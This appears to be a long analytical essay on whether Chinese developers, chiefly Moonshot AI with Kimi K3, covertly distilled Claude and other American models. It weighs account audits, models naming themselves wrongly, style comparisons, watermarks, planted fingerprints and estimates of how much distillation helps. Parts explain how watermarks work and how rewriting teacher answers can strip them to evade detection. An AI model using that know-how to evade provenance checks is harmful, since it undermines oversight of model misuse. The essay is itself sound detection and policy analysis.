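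A provider could let an outside auditor check its evidence without publishing it. The auditor would have analysts reclassify a sample of flagged and unflagged accounts from the raw records, without seeing the provider's conclusions. The sample should include large legitimate customers, safety testers and known transfer stations, because they are the most likely to cause false alarms. The audit would produce the error rates missing from the public claims.

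Checking who was behind the accounts would require records that the accuser does not control. Card issuers know who paid, and cloud companies know who rented the servers. Other AI providers' logs would also help, provided the auditor used what those providers had recorded before anyone told them what to look for. The accused company should also see a summary of the evidence and have a chance to answer it. Moonshot AI might be able to show, for example, that a senior engineer's account was private and unconnected to the others.

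The Center for AI Standards and Innovation has the technical staff to act as auditor, but it belongs to the government making the accusation, so Beijing would not accept its findings. An academic group or an auditing firm from a third country would be more credible, but the intelligence agencies might not let it see the evidence.

Such an audit could largely settle whether a company was behind a coordinated campaign. To confirm that the company trained on the answers, the auditor would also need to find traces of the company's own work in the logs, like those Anthropic says SenseTime left. In other cases the proof is in training records in Beijing, Shanghai or Hangzhou, which no American auditor can demand to see. An investigator without an insider or an intelligence source would have to look for signs of that training in the finished model.

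## Evidence in the finished model

Anyone with an account can query an accused model, and anyone with enough hardware can download an open-weight one and examine its parameters. Outsiders can therefore gather this evidence without seeing Anthropic's logs or Moonshot AI's training records. But a finished model can show at most what text it was trained on, not who collected the text or whether they lied to get it.

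### Models that give the wrong name

When asked who made it, a chatbot gives an answer learned from its training data, and most developers add examples that give the right name. If a developer trains a model on thousands of Claude's answers, and some of them include "I am Claude, made by Anthropic", the model may repeat this to its own users.

*Some models don't identify with their official name* reports a survey of 102 models, each queried 56 times in English and Chinese. More than a third of the models gave another model's name at least once. DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale did so 77% of the time, Kimi K2.5 39% and StepFun's Step 3.5 Flash 27%. The American agencies accuse the developers of all three, so the pattern looks suspicious.

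However, Claude also gets its own identity wrong. When the surveyor asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 for its name in Chinese, it answered that it was ChatGPT, and when asked in Chinese which company had developed it, it named DeepSeek. If a wrong name proved distillation, Anthropic would have distilled models from both OpenAI and DeepSeek. It is much more likely that Claude was trained on a lot of Chinese text about those two chatbots and few examples of its own name in Chinese. Moonshot AI can offer the same explanation when a Kimi model answers that it is Claude.

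*Model self identification could be subliminally transferred* shows how little training it takes to change a model's answers about its identity. The experimenters put 1,000 everyday questions to Claude Sonnet 4 and removed anything that mentioned an AI model or company. They trained OLMo-3-32B, an open model that had not yet learned to act as an assistant, on what was left, and trained another copy on human-written answers to the same questions for comparison. They then asked each copy 22 questions about its identity, eight times each.

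| Training | Answers that named Claude | Answers that named GPT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0% | 25.6% |
| 1,000 answers written by people | 2.8% | 45.5% |
| 1,000 answers from Claude Sonnet 4 | 52.8% | Not given |
| 1,000 answers from GPT-4o | Not given | 70.5% |

The name "Claude" never appeared in the answers the model trained on. The model had apparently learned from web text to link Claude's writing style with that name. When the experimenters had another model rewrite Claude's answers in caveman style ("Me talk place names by country"), the effect almost disappeared in two of the three models they tried. The third, DeepSeek V3.1, kept a little under half of it.

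This answers a common defence of the accused companies, that a competent distiller would simply delete the word "Claude" from the data. Deleting it may not be enough. But a wrong name is poor evidence. The table shows that the untrained model already named GPT in a quarter of its answers, and that training on text written entirely by people nearly doubled that share. The experimenters call direct questions about identity weak evidence. They also ran each version only once, so small differences between their figures mean little.

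Even when distillation causes a model to give a wrong name, that name may not be its teacher's. The retrained models mostly gave the names of older, better-known models in the teacher's family, because the web contains more text about those. A developer can also correct the name with a little extra training or a hidden instruction on its servers, so a model that names itself correctly may still have learned from Claude.

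### Style, opinions and gaps

A student model trained on another model's answers also picks up its characteristic phrases, its formatting and some of its opinions. These traits are harder to remove than the other model's name, but they are also harder to interpret, because most assistants resemble one another. Their developers all want them to be polite, careful and helpful, and all train them on web text that increasingly comes from chatbots.

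A model's resemblance to Claude is evidence of distillation only if the model resembles Claude more than it resembles other models. *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it* made that comparison for Kimi K3 and for Z.AI's GLM 5.2, using scenarios that tempt a model to lie.

| Share of responses that contain it | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.2 | Kimi K3 | GLM 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I want to be direct with you", or similar | 88% | 0% | 11% | 12% |
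| "genuinely" | 92% | 37% | 56% | 28% |
| A long dash | 0% | 92% | 95% | 54% |

K3 is somewhat closer to GPT-5.2 than to Claude on all three measures. It was also almost perfectly honest in these scenarios, but GPT-5.2 was just as honest, so this does not point to Claude's influence in particular. The experimenters picked the phrases by hand, and other phrases might have given different results.

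When the experimenters told GLM 5.2 that it was Claude, it used the "direct with you" phrase in 42% of responses instead of 12%. It also began to write "I appreciate" in 61% of them, though the real Claude almost never did so in these scenarios. GLM had evidently learned a caricature of Claude, which it could have got from Claude's answers or from people's posts.

An odd opinion shared by two models is better evidence of distillation than a common phrase. The researcher Jan Betley reported that Claude gives a lower probability of the AI bubble bursting when the question is about investing in Anthropic, and that K3 does the same. K3's developer, which is based in Beijing, has no obvious reason to train its model to be optimistic about Anthropic's shares. But the test was informal, and K3 could have picked up the opinion from Claude's answers on the web.

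Some people also look for gaps in what a model can do. *On Kimi K3*, thezvi's review of the model, quotes testers who found K3 surprisingly weak at computer security for a model so good at programming. One suggested that K3 had learned from American models that refuse security tasks, and so never saw them done, but thought it more likely that open-weight models were worse at hard reasoning. Another pointed out that a developer might have left security tasks out of its own training data.

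### Tests that trace a student to its teacher

Researchers have tried to replace such impressions with formal tests. One difficulty is that two models may resemble each other because they were trained on the same web pages. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) addresses this by using the student's base model, before distillation, for comparison. Any habit the base model already had did not come from the distillation.

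To test the method, the researchers needed models whose teachers they knew, but they thought most leading models might already have learned from one another. They mainly paired models from different American companies, reasoning that legal constraints limit distillation between them. Musk's testimony about xAI suggests that these constraints don't always prevent it. The researchers then tested the method on models whose developers openly name their teachers, including six that DeepSeek distilled from R1. They excluded students that distillation had made worse, so their results apply only to distillation that worked.

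An investigator would struggle to use this method on K3. It requires the version of the model from just before the alleged distillation, and an accused company has little reason to hand that over. A large developer may also train on a teacher's answers at several stages, in which case no clean "before" version exists.

*Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (2025) presents a test that needs only the student's weights. This suits the dispute well, because Moonshot AI publishes its weights and Anthropic does not. In one version of the test, the investigator lists possible teachers and the method picks the most likely one. It can pick only from that list, so it can miss the real teacher. If K3 had learned from another Chinese model that had itself learned from Claude, and the investigator listed only Claude, GPT and Gemini, the test might well pick Claude.

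*Leave It to the Experts* (2025) offers an indirect method for an investigator who can only send queries. Many large models consist of hundreds of small networks called experts and use only a few for each word; K3 uses 16 of 896. The researchers train one small model of this type to imitate the suspected student and another to imitate the suspected teacher. They then compare which experts each imitation uses for which tasks, and which experts it uses together. But this compares two imitations rather than the suspected models themselves, and a company facing sanctions would attack it on that ground.

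A model could inherit another model's traits through an intermediate one, as with Nvidia's Nemotron. According to Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026), the American company Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to write early training data for its own model, Inkling. If K2.5 learned from Claude, a test that traced Inkling to Claude could be right about where the text came from even if Thinking Machines had never queried Claude.

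All of these tests also depend on the student having trained on the teacher's words. A developer that uses Claude only as a grader may leave very little trace of Claude in its model.

### Watermarks

A provider can make its answers easier to trace by watermarking them. In a common design, software on the provider's servers splits the vocabulary into two halves, "green" and "red", before the model writes each word. The split depends on a secret key and the last few words, so it changes from word to word. The software then makes the green words slightly more likely. Readers don't notice the difference, but someone with the key can reconstruct every split and count the green words. Watermarked text contains more of them than ordinary text, in which about half the words are green.

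Sander and colleagues showed in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) that the watermark can pass to a student. As the student learns which words tend to follow which, it also picks up some of the preference for green words, so its own writing contains slightly more of them than expected. They could detect this with high confidence in an open-weight student even when only 5% of its training text was watermarked.

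Suppose Anthropic had watermarked Claude's answers and wanted to test a suspected student. It collects 10,000 tokens of the student's writing and finds that 5,200 are green. The usual measure of how surprising this is compares the excess with the variation that chance alone would produce:

z = (G − n/2) / √(n/4)

Here n is the number of tokens and G is the number of green tokens. Chance would give about 5,000 green tokens, with a standard deviation of √2,500, or 50. The actual count is 200 higher, so z = 200/50 = 4. If the student had never learned from watermarked text, a count at least this high would occur about 3 times in 100,000.

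That is strong evidence that the excess isn't luck. The calculation assumes that the tokens are independent, so the investigator must count repeated phrases only once. It also assumes a single test. Someone who tries a thousand combinations of models and keys has about a 3% chance of getting at least one such result, even if no covert distillation took place.

The figure does not measure how much the student learned. If the investigator collects a million tokens and finds 502,000 green ones, z is again 4, but the excess is 0.2% of the text instead of 2%. With enough text, a good test can find a very faint trace, so an official who reports only the odds against chance leaves out the size of the effect.

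The count also doesn't show how the watermark got into the student model. The developer may have picked up Claude's watermarked answers in web text, bought them from a data vendor who sold them as the work of human experts, or collected them through thousands of false accounts. The count would be 5,200 in all three cases. A large effect makes stray web text less likely, but it doesn't distinguish false accounts from a careless vendor.

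Detection is also harder in practice than in this example. *Watermark Basins* (2026) reports one of the larger trials, in which researchers distilled 1,200 students of 24 different designs from a watermarked teacher, using the previous few words to choose the split. At a threshold that would wrongly flag one innocent model in a thousand, an existing test caught 1.3% of the students and the paper's new test caught 45%. In a separate trial with four teachers and a looser threshold that would wrongly flag one in twenty, the new test caught between 96% and 100%.

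The looser threshold would be fine for choosing which models to examine further, but much too loose for sanctions. An official who used it on all 102 models in the survey of wrong names would expect to flag about five even if none had learned from the teacher. The strict threshold would produce a false alarm only about once in ten such surveys, but in the trial it missed more than half of the real students, so a negative result would do little to clear a company.

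The largest student in the main trial had 8.2 billion parameters. K3 has 2.8 trillion, more than 300 times as many, and its training data surely came from many sources, so the trial's detection rates may not apply to it.

A distiller can also weaken the watermark by having another model rewrite the answers before training. The watermark consists of exact word choices, so a thorough rewrite destroys most of it, while a light one leaves some of the original phrases in place. Rewriting millions of answers costs money and may make them less useful, but a company that fears sanctions could still find it worthwhile.

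### Markers for particular accounts

Providers can improve on a general watermark by making the teacher favour words that would leave a detectable trace in a student trained on its output. In *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (Xu, Robey and colleagues, 2026), a second model stands in for the student to estimate which words would leave the most detectable trace. In tests on mathematics, dialogue and programming, this method gave stronger detection than earlier watermarks with little loss of quality, even when the researchers did not know the student's design.

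A simpler method is to plant data, much as mapmakers used to draw a street that didn't exist and then look for it on competitors' maps. A false fact would harm honest customers, so the provider should use details that don't matter. For example, its software could pick one surname at random from a list of 1,000, then give it to the baker whenever a suspected account asks for a short story about one. It would do the same with 19 other trivial details.

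Months later, a new model comes out, and the provider asks it for the same 20 things. A model that was not distilled from the provider's may produce some surnames more often than others, but because the provider chose the details at random, each still has at most one chance in 1,000 of matching. The chance of three or more matches out of 20 is about one in a million.

The great advantage is that the provider can give different details to different accounts. If it gave a set of surnames to only one group of accounts, and those surnames then appeared in K3, the answers those accounts received must somehow have reached Moonshot AI. This would link the evidence in the provider's logs to the evidence in the model, and make web text a much weaker explanation unless someone in that group had posted the answers publicly.

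Planted details would still leave some doubt. If the accounts belonged to a transfer station, the developer might have bought the transcripts from its owner without controlling an account. A student model may also fail to learn a surname that appears only a few times in its training data, but a provider that repeats the surname too often makes it easy to spot. Answers that a distiller collected before the provider began planting details would not contain any.

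### The dispute over Kimi K3

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Its *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* called K3 the company's most capable model. K3 took first place in a public ranking for front-end programming, ahead of every closed model, but Moonshot conceded that it trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. Fortune reported that K3 cost $15 per million output tokens, compared with $50 for Fable.

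People soon noticed that K3 sometimes gave its name as Claude. On 17 July the team that compared its style with Claude's asked K3 its name ten times, with no other instructions, and it answered "Claude" four times. With so few trials, a true rate anywhere between about 17% and 69% would fit that result. On 20 July the team tried again and got "Kimi" all ten times. If the rate had still been 40%, the chance of this would have been below 1%, so Moonshot AI had probably changed something on its servers. Any company would want its chatbot to give the right name, so such a change isn't an admission of distillation.

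Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, ran a more careful version with comparison models. Qwen and GPT models never claimed to be Claude in 48 attempts each. K3 did, but mostly in response to one wording. When Greenblatt supplied the start of an answer and let K3 finish it, K3 also produced labels such as "claude-opus-4-5-20251101". Programmers use these labels to select a version of Claude, but Claude models don't use them to introduce themselves, so K3 can't have learned to do this just by imitating Claude's introductions. It may have learned it from public code, or from data files that recorded which model wrote each answer.

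This suggests that Claude was somewhere in K3's training data, but it doesn't show that Fable was. The date in the label is November 2025, and Kimi K2.5 already called itself Claude well before Fable came out. K3 could even have picked up the name from K2.5. The label doesn't rule Fable out either, since retrained models tend to name older versions of their teachers.

Moonshot AI first answered the rumours on 21 July, before any American official had accused it of copying Fable. 林 (2026), in *新模型爆火，月之暗面首次回应模型蒸馏、暂停新客订阅等质疑*, reported the reply of Huang Zhenxin, who runs the company's enterprise business. Huang said that the improvement in K3 came mainly from original work on its architecture and was not a distilled copy of existing models, and described a new training algorithm and two changes to the model's design, one of which helps it handle long texts. The reported denial does not rule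 out that Moonshot also trained K3 on Claude's answers, because a company can do that and still invent a better architecture.

On the same day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Fox Business that the government was "finding watermarks of our US large language models on many of the Chinese models". In the remarks quoted in Reuters' *US watermarks found on Chinese AI models Bessent tells Fox Business*, he did not say which American company had watermarked its answers, which Chinese models contained the watermarks, or how anyone had found them. *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026) notes that Bessent also threatened to sanction Chinese developers whose models were built on "theft".

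Bessent may have meant the kind of statistical watermark described above, which could be strong evidence. If so, somebody has a key, a count and a probability, and could publish at least the count and the probability. But people also use the word loosely for any telltale sign, and Bessent may have been thinking of chatbots that call themselves Claude. A test based on that sign would also flag Claude. A provider might want to keep a real watermark secret so that distillers don't learn to remove it, but that is a poor reason to stay vague once a cabinet member has announced the watermark on television.

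Michael Kratsios wrote on X on 22 July that Moonshot AI had distilled Fable on a large scale. Fedasiuk adds that he described a sophisticated platform for doing this without detection. *China's Moonshot tapped Anthropic's Fable for latest AI model, official says* (Reuters, 2026) quotes his phrase "large-scale, covert industrial distillation". *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) points out that he presented no evidence that Fable's outputs had gone into K3. Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, then called the alleged distillation a "heist".

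OpenAI was more cautious. In an interview with Bloomberg, its president, Greg Brockman, called K3 "pretty good" and said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot AI had distilled OpenAI's models (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is 'Pretty Good,' Won't Confirm Distillation*). Brockman had a commercial reason to say it had, which makes his caution more credible.

Moonshot AI's best-known reply came from an employee, Randy Xian, who wrote on 23 July that Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 had launched on 15 July. Xian joked that the company must therefore have trained a frontier model "in JUST 15 DAYS" and deserved a Guinness World Record. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that several AI experts also called the American accusations "political" and "reckless", and that some pointed out that nobody holds a copyright in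 a model's output.

The joke does rebut the claim that Moonshot AI built K3 from scratch out of Fable's answers, because training a model with 2.8 trillion parameters takes far longer than two weeks, and K3's general knowledge reportedly ends in early 2026. But distillers usually add a teacher's answers late, in a much shorter stage that turns a general model into a useful assistant. Collecting enough answers need not take long either, since Anthropic later alleged that Moonshot AI had passed almost 300,000 requests to Claude in ten days. Collecting the answers, training on them and testing the result within fifteen days would be difficult but not impossible.

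Xian's reply also deals only with Fable. In February, five months before K3, Anthropic accused Moonshot AI of taking 3.4 million exchanges from earlier Claude models. Moonshot had plenty of time to train K3 on those. Kratsios would have had a stronger case if he had accused the company of distilling Claude in general instead of naming Fable, the newest and most famous version.

Many of the sceptics instead doubted that distillation could explain why K3 was so good. Dean Ball, who had worked in the Trump White House and then joined OpenAI, didn't think its performance could be "explained away by distillation". In a review, thezvi thought it clear that Moonshot AI had distilled Claude, and equally clear that distillation was nothing close to the whole story. These doubts are reasonable, but they don't rebut the charge of distillation, which would hold even if K3's performance came mostly from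 Moonshot AI's own work.

The review also quotes a guess by the researcher Gavin Leech that 15% of K3's unusual gains on benchmarks came from distilling Claude. Leech attributes 3 of those 15 percentage points to imitating Claude's outputs and the other 12 to using leading models to grade or select text that Moonshot AI's own models had written. If this guess is roughly right, most of the benefit from distillation came from methods that the tests in this section would probably miss.

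| Claim about K3 or Chinese models | What its backers made public | What it would show if true |
|---|---|---|
| American watermarks in many Chinese models (Bessent) | No provider, method or result | Exposure to American models' text, by any route |
| Covert distillation of Fable for K3 (Kratsios) | No evidence | The full charge |
| K3 gives its name as Claude | Counts and examples of its answers | Text by or about Claude in the training data |
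| K3 writes and thinks like Claude | Phrase counts and informal comparisons, with mixed results | Some influence from Claude, by any route |
| Over 23 million exchanges with Claude, May to July 2026 (Anthropic, in September) | A total and a description, but no logs | Access to Claude's answers, not training on them |

The last two months of that period, June and July, overlap with the final preparation and launch of K3. Together, Anthropic's logs and K3's tendency to call itself Claude make it likely that Moonshot AI trained on some of Claude's answers, but the public evidence does not establish that it trained K3 on answers from Fable.

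Anthropic or the government could improve on this without revealing intelligence sources. If Fable's answers contain a watermark, a neutral laboratory could receive the key in confidence, run the test on K3 and several unsuspected models, and publish all the green counts. Including Claude's American competitors would show how often ordinary web text produces the same result. Anthropic could then retire the key, so that distillers would learn nothing they could use against the next one.

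## How much distillation contributes to a rival model

If a neutral laboratory found Fable's watermark in Kimi K3, K3 must have learned something from Fable's text, but K3 might have been just as good without that text. The law mostly lets officials ignore this possibility. Commerce can list a company that gained nothing from its queries, and both bills cover failed attempts. But how much distillation helps still matters in deciding whether sanctions are a good idea.

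Blocking sanctions can ruin a company's foreign business, so they are easier to justify if distillation saved the company two years of research than if it saved two weeks. A small benefit would make the heaviest penalties look excessive, though lighter ones could still be fair, because a government may want to deter fraud whatever the fraudster gains. A small benefit would also reduce the harm officials can claim. If a Chinese model would have learned to write cyber exploits three months later without distillation, officials can blame distillation only for the three months in which the model had that ability early.

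The size of the benefit also affects how people can fairly describe the model. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has spoken of Chinese models built on "theft". That description would be misleading for a model that gained only a little from covert distillation, even if the developer deserved to be punished. Similarly, a university may expel an undergraduate for cheating in one exam out of thirty, but it would be odd to say that she owes her whole education to cheating.

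### Core or supplement

The NSA, CISA and FBI call distillation the core of the six companies' AI development and write that it gives the companies "significantly shorter AI development timelines" and lower training costs. The agencies' summary gives no figures for either benefit.

Nathan Lambert, the open-model researcher, is much more skeptical that distillation is crucial to how Chinese companies refine their models. Responding to Anthropic's February 2026 disclosure in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, he calls the effect of DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible. He takes the other two campaigns more seriously, and thinks that a developer with no training method of its own for a skill can gain a great deal by distilling it. He also sees why Chinese companies would want to distill more than others do, since buying answers gets them more computing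 power without buying chips. But he notes that a teacher model's answers sometimes make the student model worse.

Lambert also expects distillation from stronger models to become harder as training relies more on reinforcement learning. The student model has to generate its own practice answers, which takes up most of the computing. Claude's answers can't replace them, so a distiller still has to pay for that computing. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), DeepSeek's R1-Zero, an early version of R1, learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, with no worked examples to imitate.

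This is a good argument about copying answers, but a teacher can help with reinforcement learning in other ways. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) describes a student that practised on physics problems written by a stronger model, and counts this as indirect distillation because the teacher's grasp of physics limits what the student can learn from the problems. A teacher can also grade the student's attempts. Gavin Leech guessed that most of K3's gain from distillation came from grading and selection. Reinforcement learning may therefore change what distillers ask for without making the teacher much less useful.

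Sokhansanj's evidence for doubt is that DeepSeek has one of China's most powerful models despite having made far fewer exchanges than Moonshot AI or MiniMax. This argument was reasonable in July 2026, but it was weakened in September, when Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek more than 12 million exchanges from two weeks of July alone. It may still hold for the models Sokhansanj had in mind, which came out before those exchanges, provided that DeepSeek wasn't also collecting answers that Anthropic had missed or that came from other American companies.

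Benchmark scores cannot separate Chinese companies' own progress from what they gained by distilling, as the American think tank SCSP concedes. Its October 2026 report, *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, compares the best American and Chinese models on an index that combines more than fifty tests. The gap was roughly 26 points in September 2023, 3 points in January 2025 and 9 points in November 2025. It widened during 2025 even though the distillation campaigns were under way, but this doesn't rule out distillation as the driver of China's progress. American developers may have sped up that year, and without distillation the gap might have widened more.

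### Counting tokens

The agencies infer the importance of distillation from its scale, so it is worth comparing the number of answers with the amount of text that goes into a model. Anthropic counts exchanges, not tokens, and the conversion requires an assumption. The table assumes 5,000 tokens of usable text per exchange. It compares the totals with the 14.8 trillion tokens on which DeepSeek pre-trained V3, a figure given in *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025). (Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict ordinary text.)

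| Exchanges that Anthropic reported | Tokens at 5,000 each | Compared with V3's pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, February disclosure: 150,000 | 0.75 billion | 0.005% |
| MiniMax, February disclosure: 13 million | 65 billion | 0.44% |
| DeepSeek, two weeks of July: 12.1 million | 60.5 billion | 0.41% |
| Alibaba, May to July: 151 million | 755 billion | 5.1% |

The assumed number of tokens per exchange makes little difference to the first row. Lambert assumes 10,000 to 25,000, and even 25,000 would bring DeepSeek's total to only 0.025%, so the 150,000 exchanges look trivial by this comparison.

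The 150,000 exchanges would make up a much larger share of the data for fine-tuning, the later stage that turns a general model into an assistant. According to the survey, R1's fine-tuning set had about 800,000 examples. If each exchange yielded one example, 150,000 would be almost 19% of a set that size.

That figure compares only sizes, and doesn't mean that Claude wrote a fifth of R1's examples. According to the survey, DeepSeek's own model wrote candidate answers and the company kept the best. The share also depends on the set chosen. DeepSeek used about 1.5 million examples to fine-tune V3, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), and the share of that set would be 10%. Measured in tokens, DeepSeek's 0.75 billion would be less than 4% of the 20-billion-token fine-tuning set for Olmo 3, an American open model that Lambert helped to build. MiniMax's 65 billion would be more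 than three times that whole set.

The same 150,000 exchanges can be 0.005% or 19% of the total, depending on which total is used. Which figure is more informative depends on how much a model can learn from a small set of examples.

### What a small set can do

In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff and colleagues chose 1,000 difficult questions, mostly in mathematics, and collected a Google Gemini model's reasoning traces and answers. They trained one of Alibaba's Qwen models on this data, which took 26 minutes on sixteen advanced chips. Before training, the Qwen model solved 8 of the 30 problems in a hard American mathematics competition. Afterwards it solved 15, and 17 when they also made it reason for longer.

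The choice of examples mattered more than their number. The model solved only 11 problems after training on a thousand examples picked at random from the same pool of 59,000, and 16 after training on the whole pool. The test had only 30 problems, so the difference between 15 and 16 isn't meaningful, but the experiment shows that a token count can be a very poor guide to the effect on a model.

Alibaba had already paid to pre-train Qwen on an enormous amount of mathematics. The thousand examples mainly taught the model to work through a problem at length before answering, and they would have achieved very little without that earlier training.

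More recent work suggests that the gain also depends on the skill. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) trained very small students on about 400 articles labelled by different teachers. The student of a reasoning model scored 76.2 on checks of its summaries, while the student of an ordinary model of the same size scored 57.0. When the two students only had to sort articles into fixed categories, they scored 57.8 and 55.3, which the researchers treat as a tie. A developer could therefore benefit greatly from Claude in programming and hardly at all in some other task, which a single percentage for the whole model would hide.

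The evidence on whether imitation beats reinforcement learning is mixed. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compared two copies of a mid-sized Qwen model, one trained by reinforcement learning and the other on R1's answers. The first scored 47.0% on the same mathematics competition and the second 72.6%. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) found that reinforcement learning did better in almost all of its comparisons. Its usual teacher had only 14 billion parameters, while R1 has 671 billion, so one likely explanation is that models learn more from a much stronger teacher. If so, experiments with small teachers understate what Chinese companies could learn from Claude.

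Javaheri and colleagues also found that distillation followed by reinforcement learning beat either method alone, at least in models of up to 3 billion parameters. The reason is that reinforcement learning can only reward a correct answer if the student sometimes produces one. If the student has a probability p of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is:

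P = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A student model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts has a 1.6% chance of producing at least one correct answer in 16 attempts, so training on that problem will usually teach it nothing. If the teacher's examples raise its success rate to 5% per attempt, the chance rises to 56%, and the student can then improve through its own practice.

This makes it hard to divide the credit. The teacher supplied a few examples and the developer supplied nearly all the computing, but the practice might have failed without the examples. The question of what percentage of the finished model came from Claude may have no good answer, just as there is none for what percentage of a fire came from the match. A more useful question is how much worse the model would have been, or how much later it would have arrived, without the examples.

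### The limits of imitation

Imitation can also make a student model look better than it is. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained small models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters thought the models' answers were competitive with ChatGPT's, but the models had mostly learned its style. On tasks that the training answers didn't cover well, they closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT.

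A student can also be too small to learn what the teacher knows. In *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026), a 1.7-billion-parameter student performed worse than its teacher under every training recipe tested. Allowing more model calls almost always improved the teacher's performance, but the student's showed no clear trend. A 4-billion-parameter student outperformed the teacher. *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports something similar for a 0.6-billion-parameter student, which got a more useful training signal from correct solutions in its own style than from much larger outside models.

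These limits probably don't protect American companies much, because the accused developers work with very large models. But the experiments show that the results of distillation depend heavily on what the student's developer starts with. A company that can benefit from millions of Claude's answers already has a large, well-trained model that it didn't get from Claude. This is a serious problem for the agencies' "core" claim, even if distillation adds a lot at the end of training.

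### The delays of November 2026

Experiments on small models can't show what would happen if a large Chinese developer lost access to its teacher models. Something close to that happened in the autumn of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic made their models harder to distil.

The clearest case is Z.AI's GLM-5.5, which was due in November. One anonymous source blamed its delay partly on those safeguards. According to the Reuters report that The Business Times carried on 26 November, Z.AI had then hoped to finish training the model and release it by the end of the year. The same source said new American restrictions on computing could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

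Those restrictions, in force since 19 November, require a licence to supply American chips to a foreign data centre if the centre gives companies from China and other embargoed countries more than a set amount of computing power. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) puts the threshold at the equivalent of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. The rule was a week old when Reuters reported that a model due in November still wasn't fully trained, so it can't explain much of that delay unless data centres had begun to turn Chinese customers away before it took effect. It could explain the further delay into 2027.

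According to the insiders, the safeguards explain part of a one- to two-month delay. This is the closest thing to a natural experiment in the public record, but it is a poor one. GLM-5.5 has roughly 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as the model Z.AI had been building on, and very large models are often late for ordinary reasons. There is no similar company that never distilled to serve as a control. The person who blamed the safeguards may also have preferred that explanation to blaming the engineering.

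Even if the safeguards caused the entire delay, that would not show that Z.AI had no substitute for distillation. It may have planned its training around answers it expected to get, and needed a few weeks to find a replacement. Z.AI still released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, on 23 November, and says that a new design lets the model match others three or four times its size.

Moonshot AI began to distil Google's and Meta's models after OpenAI's and Anthropic's became harder to copy, according to *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026), which also relies on Reuters. A person familiar with the company said that the safeguards had slowed its work. The switch suggests that Moonshot still considers distillation worthwhile. Because Moonshot had other models to distil, any delay reflects the difference between the best teacher models and the next best,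 and would understate the total benefit of having a teacher.

Moonshot estimates that a year or more would pass between its releases if it lost all its overseas computing. This is the longest delay in these reports, and it does not involve distillation. KIberblick cites a report in The Information that Nvidia chips abroad were decisive for K3. The comparison with Z.AI is rough, because the companies differ and the safeguards only made distillation harder, while Moonshot assumed a complete loss of overseas computing. Still, it suggests that these companies depend more on computing power than on answers from American models.

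### What would measure the benefit

The obvious test is to train the same model with and without the teacher's answers and compare the results. *Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training* (2026) measures the effect of distillation as the share of the gap between student and teacher that it closes:

D = (S₁ − S₀) / (T − S₀)

Here S₀ is the student's score before distillation, S₁ is its score afterwards, and T is the teacher's score. If the student's score rises from 40 to 60 and the teacher scores 80, D is 50%.

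This would overstate the case against a Chinese company, because a company without access to Claude wouldn't have stopped at 40. It would have used its own model, an open-weight model or human experts to produce other examples. If those had brought the student to 55, Claude's answers would have added only 5 points, or a fifth of the 25-point gap that would have remained between student and teacher. Sokhansanj suggests asking whether open-weight models that anyone can download would provide the same help. That seems the right comparison for sanctions, since Washington can't take those models back.

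An American laboratory could run the experiment with a large open-weight model that has not yet been fine-tuned. It would train one copy on Claude's answers and another on the best substitutes available in China, with the same budget, and then give both the same reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning is essential because it may shrink or widen the difference seen after fine-tuning. The laboratory should also train a third copy with Claude as the grader, since Claude's grading may be more valuable than its answers.

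The tests should also vary the amount of teacher data, as in *ReAD* (2026), which distils one skill at a time with budgets such as 20, 80 and 150 million tokens and records the change in every other skill. If each exchange averaged 5,000 tokens, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would be five times the largest of those budgets. Repeating the test at the scale Anthropic reported for Alibaba would show whether the last 100 million exchanges add anything, or whether most of the benefit comes from the first few thousand, as *s1* suggests it might.

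The most useful result for policy would be how long the copy trained without Claude takes to catch up. To measure this, the laboratory could keep training that copy and record the extra computing and weeks of work it needed. Just Security puts the average Chinese lag behind the best American models at about seven months since 2023. If the copy needed three more weeks, distillation would be a minor part of the competition. If it needed another seven months, or never caught up in cyber skills, the agencies would have a much better case for calling distillation the core.

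The experiment would measure how much distillation can improve a model of that kind, but not how much it improved K3 or GLM-5.5, because that depends on training recipes outsiders don't have. Developers routinely test a new source of data by training with and without it, so Moonshot AI and Z.AI may already have run the comparison. Officials would learn more about the benefit from an insider who disclosed those results than from another count of exchanges.

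## What a sanction would reach beyond its target

Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026, and Lawfare notes that anyone can download, run and build on them. A sanction on the company for distilling Claude would therefore also affect American companies and universities that had nothing to do with the distillation. The size of the effect would depend on the type of sanction. Adding a company to the Entity List restricts what people may send to it. Blocking sanctions forbid Americans to deal with the company at all, so they also restrict what Americans may buy or receive from it.

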